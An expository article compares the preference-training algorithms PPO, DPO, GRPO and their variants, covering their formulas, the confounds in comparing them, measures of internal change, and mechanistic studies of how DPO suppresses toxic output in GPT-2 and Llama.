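# What PPO, DPO, GRPO and related algorithms change inside language models

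## The algorithms and the measurements

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are algorithms for training large language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. All three are meant to raise the probability of answers that people prefer, or that a checker marks as correct, relative to other answers. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 in work on simulated robots and video games, and companies later used it to turn text predictors into assistants. A group at Stanford University published DPO in 2023 as a simpler way to learn from human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical problems, and it is now commonly used to train models to reason.

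Engineers mostly compare these algorithms by the answers the finished models give. A smaller body of research compares the models' weights and internal activity before and after training. The main difficulty in this research is to tell which internal differences the algorithm caused, because the algorithm is rarely the only thing that changes. A DPO run and a GRPO run usually also differ in their training answers and learning rate, and often in the model they start from, and any of these could produce an internal difference.

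### Policy, reference model, reward and divergence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Most of the algorithms also compare the policy with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of the training stage.

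The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores an answer. In some runs a program supplies it, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct; this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In others it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between two answers. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

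The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers lies from that of the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when their distributions agree. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the order matters. A training program cannot sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from sampled ones.

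Reward and divergence come together in the objective behind most preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. They give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers in its training data, and a policy without a penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

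### Supervised fine-tuning and PPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward, and it usually comes before the other methods. It trains the model to reproduce given answers from a fixed dataset $D$:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The term inside the sum is the log-probability of the token at position $t$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Raising $J_{\text{SFT}}$ makes each answer token more likely at its position. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives how one training step changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The step raises the answer token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The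 increase is therefore larger for less likely answer tokens, proportional to 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9.

PPO learns from answers that the policy itself has written. It treats writing as a series of decisions, in which the situation is the prompt with the tokens so far and the decision is the next token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the central formula, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives it in a form for language models:

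$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A recent snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated the answers. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it starts at 1. The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the token led to more reward than expected and negative if it led to less.

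The clip limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the policy wrote it, and a token with negative advantage stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. The minimum in the objective makes the clip one-sided, so a token with positive advantage that has become only 0.7 times as likely still contributes, which pushes its probability back up. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The clipped objective scored 0.82 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the objective with neither scored −0.39. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

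To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a value function $V$, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the answer. For each token, PPO computes $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which is the reward at that token, plus the discounted prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later reward. The advantage is the sum of $\delta_t$ and the values of $\delta$ at later tokens, with weights that shrink at each step. In language models, the value function is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, so it requires extra memory and computation.

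The term "KL penalty" refers to two things here. The penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested limits how far a single update moves the policy from the one just before it. Language-model trainers add a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model over the whole run. They subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at every token, while the score for the answer is usually added only at the last token.

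### DPO

DPO starts from the same penalized objective and removes both the reward model and the sampling during training. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by $e$, about 2.7. The difficulty is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy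 alone:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(h)],\qquad h=\beta\,\big(d(y_w)-d(y_l)\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The average is over a fixed set of answer pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The log-ratio $d(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. The margin $h$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios. Training lowers the loss by widening this margin, which can happen even as both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

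DPO builds the limit on divergence into its formula, through $\beta$ and the reference model, instead of measuring divergence in a separate term. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, point out that this guarantees the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. Before reaching it, a policy can drift in ways that an explicit penalty would discourage.

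### GRPO

GRPO keeps PPO's sampling and clipping and drops the value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the learned prediction:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big\}\right],\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

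The advantage $\hat A_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, whereas PPO can give each token its own. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the answer's tokens, so a token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer.

GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward into the objective. The penalty's estimate for one token is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)-1$, which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and about 144,000 questions. It updated the policy once per round of sampling, so the ratio was still exactly 1 when training computed the gradient, and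 the clip had no effect.

### KTO, SimPO, ORPO and DAPO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (*KTO*, 2024) learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Its loss compares the change in each answer's log-probability with the policy's average divergence from the reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) resembles DPO but has no reference model. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length and trains the policy to score the preferred answer above the other by a fixed margin. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also has no reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a term that compares the odds of the two answers, where an answer's odds are its probability divided by one minus that probability.

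DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO. It sets separate upper and lower clip limits, averages the loss over all tokens in the group together, and discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trained with DAPO and also left out the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that common training libraries, including TRL, implement "GRPO" with DAPO's token averaging. Two studies of GRPO may therefore have trained with different objectives.

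### One gradient with different weights

These methods share a common core. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights, in one form for all of them:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1{|y|}\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes a given token more likely, and it depends only on the model and the text. The algorithm supplies the weight $w_t$, which determines how strongly to move in that direction, or against it if the weight is negative.

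| Method | Where the answers come from | Weight on each token's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | fixed set of given answers | 1 |
| DPO | fixed set of pairs | $+\beta\sigma(-h)$ for the preferred answer, $-\beta\sigma(-h)$ for the rejected one |
| PPO | the policy | $A_t$, different for each token |
| GRPO | the policy | $\hat A_i+\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ |

The PPO and GRPO rows hold for the first update after sampling, when the clip is inactive. The DPO row follows Rafailov and colleagues, who sum over tokens, whereas *DeepSeekMath* averages over them. *DeepSeekMath* also omits the leading $\beta$ from the DPO weight in its appendix, and this omission changes the size of every DPO step.

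To see how GRPO computes its weights, suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and a checker marks two answers correct, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. With four correct answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1. With one, they would be about +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success receives a large weight. If all eight answers are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no advantage.

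*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) turns this into an exact identity for rewards of 0 or 1. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the average gradient of the correct answers minus that of the wrong answers. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example and peaks at 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would use advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, which gives easy and hard problems relatively less weight. Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

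The DPO weight depends instead on the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model. At the start of training the two models are equal, so both log-ratios are zero, $h=0$ and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on every pair is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. Suppose the policy then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged. Over an answer of 100 tokens, this makes each token about 10% more likely on average. Now $h=1$, $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27 and the weight has fallen to 0.027. At a shift of 20 it is 0.012, and at 50 it is below 0.001. If the policy shifts towards the rejected answer, the weight rises towards its ceiling of 0.1.

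DPO thus gives a pair little weight once the policy has separated its two answers. A GRPO weight depends on the policy's success rate on the prompt, and it does not shrink for an answer that has already become much more likely, as long as other answers in the group still fail. The two algorithms also use the reference model differently. In GRPO, its contribution to the weight starts at zero and stays small for moderate shifts away from the reference. With $\beta=0.04$, a token that has become half as likely as under the reference model gains 0.04 in weight, compared with an advantage of 1.73.

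SFT gives every answer a weight of 1, but in reinforcement learning terms this rewards unlikely answers more. *InfoSFT* (2026) rewrites SFT as if the policy had sampled the answers itself. A given answer $y^*$ then has an effective reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, and all other answers have a reward of zero. If the policy gives $y^*$ a probability of one in a thousand, its effective reward is 1,000. An on-policy method would rarely sample that answer or learn from it.

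### GRPO is not equivalent to DPO

Several papers argue that GRPO and DPO are closely related. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with rewards of 0 or 1 and no clipping, the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average of the differences between the gradients for correct and wrong answers, taken in pairs. The DPO gradient also combines such differences with positive weights. In *It Takes Two* (2025), Wu and colleagues recast GRPO as a form of contrastive learning related to DPO. They report that training with groups of two answers performed on par with groups of 16, while using an eighth of the sampled answers and over 70% less training time.

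GRPO and DPO are most similar when GRPO uses a group of two answers. If one answer is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, and GRPO's update is half the difference between their log-probability gradients. DPO's first step on the same pair is this update times $\beta$, if both methods treat answer length alike. The constant $\beta$ acts much like a lower learning rate. After the first step the updates differ further, because DPO's weight on the pair shrinks as the margin grows.

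Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves by counterexample that GRPO differs formally from DPO when groups contain more than two answers. Suppose four answers to one prompt have rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2.0. If the group contains all four, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the advantages of the same two answers differ by only about 0.91, or 0.89 with the paper's rounding. In DPO, the margin between two answers depends only on those answers and the prompt, so no rewriting of DPO can reproduce this dependence on the rest of the group.

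The proof and the kinship results are compatible because both methods raise the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones but differ in how strongly they do so for each pair. Gaikwad's definition of equivalence is also loose, since it requires the same ordering of answers and the same optimal decisions but not the same gradients. Of the 33 methods in the analysis, ten share DPO's form. SimPO and ORPO share another form, although only ORPO contains an SFT term. PPO falls outside the analysis because its loss contains no pairs.

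The formulas make an internal difference between algorithms possible, but only experiments can show whether it appears. Gaikwad notes that two equivalent objectives can still lead to different weights, because their gradients differ in size during training. Two provably different objectives may also produce internal changes that no measurement can distinguish.

### What changes along with the algorithm

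The most important factor that varies with the algorithm is the source of the answers. PPO and GRPO normally train on-policy, on answers from the current or very recent policy, while standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set. This difference is mostly a convention. Online DPO, which *ReNCE* (2026) discusses as an alternative to GRPO, generates new pairs from the policy as it changes. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, interpret the group-based update behind GRPO as one that also works on answers from other sources, with suitable regularization and choice of data.

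The source of the training answers can affect results even when the loss stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model using rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. One version sampled from the starting model and the other, the online version, from the current policy. Both used the same loss and correctness rule. On two mathematical benchmarks, they performed about equally early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. GRPO did better still, but this comparison changed both the algorithm and the source of rewards, since GRPO used a reward model instead of the correctness rule.

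A theoretical argument also supports a difference. Raheja and Pochhi report a result on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the answers a policy might give. To reach the optimum, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers of every candidate policy, while online methods need coverage of only the best policy's answers because they can explore.

Data can outweigh the objective in the finished model's behavior too. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two base models with SFT and five preference objectives on common source datasets, then tested them on a different kind of text. On news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO had win rates between 78.5% and 83.4% against reference summaries when their training included synthetic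 data from the target domain. DPO alone ranged from 38.3% to 78.5% depending on the data used in its training stages. A language model judged the summaries, and win rates don't directly measure the models' internals. Still, if the data varies in a comparison of algorithms, researchers could easily mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the algorithm.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and typical values differ by method. *DeepSeekMath* trained its policy at $10^{-6}$ and its reward model, an ordinary supervised network, at $2\times10^{-5}$, twenty times higher. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each step moves a single weight by roughly the learning rate or less. A thousand steps at $10^{-6}$ can therefore move a weight by about 0.001 at most, whatever the loss. Small weight changes after reinforcement learning may reflect a low learning rate or a short run. Using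 the same learning rate does not make methods fully comparable, because they multiply their gradients by factors that differ in size and change differently over time.

The last choice made alongside the algorithm is which parameters to train. Full training changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W+BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Under any algorithm, the change to the matrix then has a rank of at most 16, meaning it can act in at most 16 directions. Comparing a DPO run that used LoRA with a GRPO run that used full training would therefore show a difference in rank caused by LoRA.

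Researchers can control most of these factors. *CLIPO* (2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and two related methods using the same data, starting model, sampling settings, batches and learning rate ($10^{-6}$), so only the objective and the way of combining advantages differed. It measured performance, but the same design also suits a study of model internals.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same structure but different weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common layout. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer then applies an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to these vectors. Many papers call the MLP a feed-forward network.

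Attention moves information between positions in the text. It has four weight matrices:

- The query matrix $W_q$ and the key matrix $W_k$ produce vectors whose match decides how much one position draws on another.
- The value matrix $W_v$ produces the content that moves.
- The output matrix $W_o$ converts the result for the rest of the model.

The MLP works on each position separately. Its gate and up matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, expand the vector into a larger space, where a nonlinear function lets some components through and suppresses others. The down matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, then returns the result to the vector's original size. Together with the four attention matrices, this makes seven matrices per layer, or 224 in a model with 32 layers.

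Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum:

$$H^{(\ell)}=H^{(0)}+\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}O^{\,i}_{\text{attn}}+\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}O^{\,i}_{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ is the vector for the original token and each $O$ is the output of one block in one layer. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into logits. Later blocks receive everything that earlier blocks have added, so a small change in an early layer can affect the rest of the model.

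### Measures of change

The simplest internal measurement is the weight update, the change in a weight matrix $\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$. Its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of $W_{\text{before}}$ makes updates to matrices of different sizes comparable. The update sparsity is the share of entries that stay unchanged, which depends on the number format and on the threshold below which a change counts as zero.

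The directions in which an update acts must be measured separately from its size. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the stretching factors are its singular values. A matrix that turns $(a,b)$ into $(3a,b)$ has singular values 3 and 1, so it acts most strongly along the first axis. The principal directions of a pretrained matrix are those with the largest singular values. The singular values of an update show whether the change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the stable rank is a softer count that gives less weight to the small ones.

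Cosine similarity, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It can be used to check whether two runs moved the weights in the same direction, by treating each run's update as one long vector. Because these vectors have so many dimensions, two unrelated random updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002 in absolute value, so even 0.05 would be evidence that the updates have something in common.

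Weights tell only part of the story, since an update has no effect on inputs that never point in the directions it changes. A second group of measures therefore compares activations, the vectors that appear inside the model as it processes text. Cosine similarity works here as well, for the same token before and after training. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of vectors. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models on the same inputs, one row per input, with the mean of each column removed. The linear version is

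$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. In effect, it makes a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other, and then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale, so it can compare models whose internal axes do not line up. The directions with the most variation dominate it. A CKA of 0.99 can therefore hide a change in a weak direction that matters greatly for one behavior, such as refusing a harmful request. Finding a change of that kind takes more specific tools, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from the activations.

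### The test for a signature

An algorithm has a signature if changing only the algorithm, while keeping the same starting model, data and settings, produces a measurable difference inside the trained model. The settings include the learning rate, the number of steps, the batch size and the choice between LoRA and full training.

The difference must also be larger than the variation between runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds. The seed affects the order of the data and, in on-policy training, the answers that the policy samples. If the updates from two GRPO runs have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and those from a GRPO run and a DPO run also have a similarity of 0.3, the difference between GRPO and DPO can't be attributed to the algorithm. A signature should also reappear with other starting models and datasets, because a difference found in one model family may be specific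 to that family.

Researchers can hold the data fixed for on-policy methods in two ways. They can give every algorithm the same prompts and source of reward, and let the models trained with PPO and GRPO generate their own answers. This is close to real use, but it mixes the effects of sampling and the loss. Or they can fix the answers too and compute each loss on the same text, which isolates the effect of the loss but trains GRPO in a way that few people do. Intermediate runs help separate the two effects. If a trait appears in models trained with online DPO but not offline DPO, and appears with GRPO only when the model trains on newly generated answers, the trait comes from sampling.

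## How DPO reduces toxic output in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of what DPO changes inside a language model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium to avoid toxic text, such as insults and obscenities, and compared the model before and after training, down to single neurons. GPT-2 Medium has 355 million weights in 24 layers, which is very small by current standards. They also trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model about twenty times larger. They tested no other algorithm, so their study can't by itself show which changes are specific to DPO, but they proposed a specific mechanism that other researchers could test.

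### Neurons that promote toxic words

GPT-2 has a simpler MLP than most current models, with no gate matrix. It expands each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 components. Each of these components is a neuron with its own key vector $k_i$ and value vector $v_i$, and the MLP's output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input $x$. The neuron adds its value vector, scaled by the activation $m_i$, to the residual stream. The activation function $g$ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values between about −0.17 and 0.

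A neuron's value vector can make particular words more likely. If $e_w$ is the output vector for word $w$, a neuron with activation $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ adds $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to that word's logit, ignoring later layers and normalization. If the activation is 1 and the dot product is 2, the word's odds are multiplied by about 7.4.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe is a single direction in the last layer's residual stream, and it classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to this direction. The words that the top vectors promoted most were largely swear words, insults and sexual terms.

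They tested these vectors by subtracting them from the residual stream while GPT-2 generated text. The prompts were 1,199 sentence openings known to provoke very toxic continuations, and Perspective API, an automated service, estimated how likely people were to perceive each continuation as toxic. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.453. Subtracting the value vector closest to the probe lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction itself lowered it to 0.245.

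### Training that hardly moved the weights

For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair without any intervention. They produced the rejected one with PPLM, which shifts a model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it generates text, guided here by the toxicity probe. They later used the same probe's direction to find the toxic neurons, so a change along that direction after training may result as much from these unusual data as from DPO.

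After DPO, the toxicity score was 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights barely changed, and the toxic key and value vectors were still in place. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001, except in the output matrix, where it was somewhat larger.

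The low learning rate explains much of this. Training used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and converged after about 6,700 pairs in batches of four, or roughly 1,700 steps. Over that many steps, a single weight could hardly have moved by more than about 0.002, regardless of the loss.

### The proposed offset

The toxic vectors were intact after DPO, but Lee and colleagues found that the toxic neurons' activations had dropped on the toxic prompts, so the vectors contributed less to the output. A neuron has a positive activation only when the residual stream lies in the region where its dot product with the neuron's key vector is positive. After DPO, the residual stream fell outside the toxic neurons' regions more often.

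They measured the displacement just before the MLP in layer 19, which contains the value vector closest to the probe:

$$\delta=x_{\text{DPO}}-x_{\text{GPT-2}}$$

The displacement pointed in much the same direction for different prompts, so the paper describes it as an offset that DPO adds to the residual stream. The offset had to come from earlier layers, but most value vectors in the layers just before had moved in the opposite direction.

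The activation function explains how changes to value vectors against the offset can move the residual stream along it. Most neurons are inactive on any given input, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a small negative activation, not zero. Multiplying a change in the neuron's value vector by this negative activation reverses the change's direction. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by 0.001 against the offset, the neuron's output moves by 0.0001 along the offset. The 19 layers before layer 19 contain 77,824 neurons, and if all of them changed in this way, their contributions would add up to about 7.8. So tiny changes can move the residual stream a long way while each neuron keeps nearly all of its original function. This part of the explanation rests on cosine similarities and average activations. Reversing the changes in the value vectors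 and checking whether the offset disappeared would have been a stronger test.

In Llama-2-7B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138 and also left the toxic vectors in place, but Lee and colleagues found no comparable movement of earlier value vectors. Llama-2 has gated MLPs, in which two numbers multiply to give each neuron's activation, and both numbers fell for the toxic neurons. The offset they found in GPT-2 is therefore not a general result of DPO and probably depends on the model's design.

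Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in alignment objectives keeps the changes small and spreads them over all layers. They contrast their results with earlier experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning without a KL term produced localized changes in late layers. Those experiments also used synthetic tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

### Restoring the toxic behavior

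If DPO only teaches the model to avoid activating the toxic neurons, making these neurons easier to activate should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues strengthened the response of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2, without further training. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. Similar interventions on about eight neurons in Llama-2 raised its score to between 0.217 and 0.244, less than halfway back to its pre-DPO score of 0.359.

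The test shows that GPT-2 could still produce toxic text after DPO and that amplifying a few neurons was enough to trigger it. It is weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed the toxicity, because amplifying neurons that promote swear words would probably make a model more toxic even if DPO had worked mainly through other neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Silencing a neuron is a better test of whether it matters than subtracting a toxic vector from the residual stream, because silencing removes only that neuron's contribution, while subtraction removes whatever any neuron has added in the toxic direction. A workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, silenced the most toxic neurons and attributed only 31.8% of DPO's toxicity reduction to their deactivation. It also reported that DPO further activates anti-toxic neurons, whose value vectors point away from the toxic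 direction.

*Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the study, used the same GPT-2 models, prompts and scoring service as Lee and colleagues. Its main method was activation patching, which involves running the original model with selected neurons set to their activations after DPO.

| Change to the original GPT-2 | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
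| 128 toxic neurons set to zero | 0.409 |
| 128 toxic neurons patched | 0.404 |
| All neurons whose toxic contribution fell after DPO patched | 0.114 |
| DPO training itself | 0.208 |

Patching the toxic neurons reduced toxicity by 0.049, a fifth of DPO's 0.245 reduction. Only 36 of the 128 neurons had positive activations to begin with, so the other 92 had no positive activation to reduce.

To divide the reduction among all 98,304 MLP neurons, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's output along the probe direction $W$ had fallen:

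$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\big)\cdot\frac{W}{\|W\|}$$

By this measure, toxic neurons with dampened activations accounted for 4.9% of the reduction. This is lower than the one-fifth share found by patching because the formula counts only a neuron's direct contribution along the probe direction, while patching also captures its effects on later layers and on the words the model produces.

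*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) revises the workshop paper and adds three larger models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is a coauthor. The revised study attributes between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons across the four models, with 23.9% in GPT-2. These figures replace the workshop paper's 31.8% and somewhat strengthen the case against the original explanation.

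The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity | Share of these neurons, GPT-2 | Share, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
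| toxic | negative | becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| anti-toxic | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| anti-toxic | negative | rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

In the last group, an anti-toxic neuron with an activation of −0.10 adds a little toxicity because the negative activation reverses its value vector. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, this contribution halves. GPT-2 has many such neurons because 87% of its MLP neurons have negative activations, compared with about half in the larger models.

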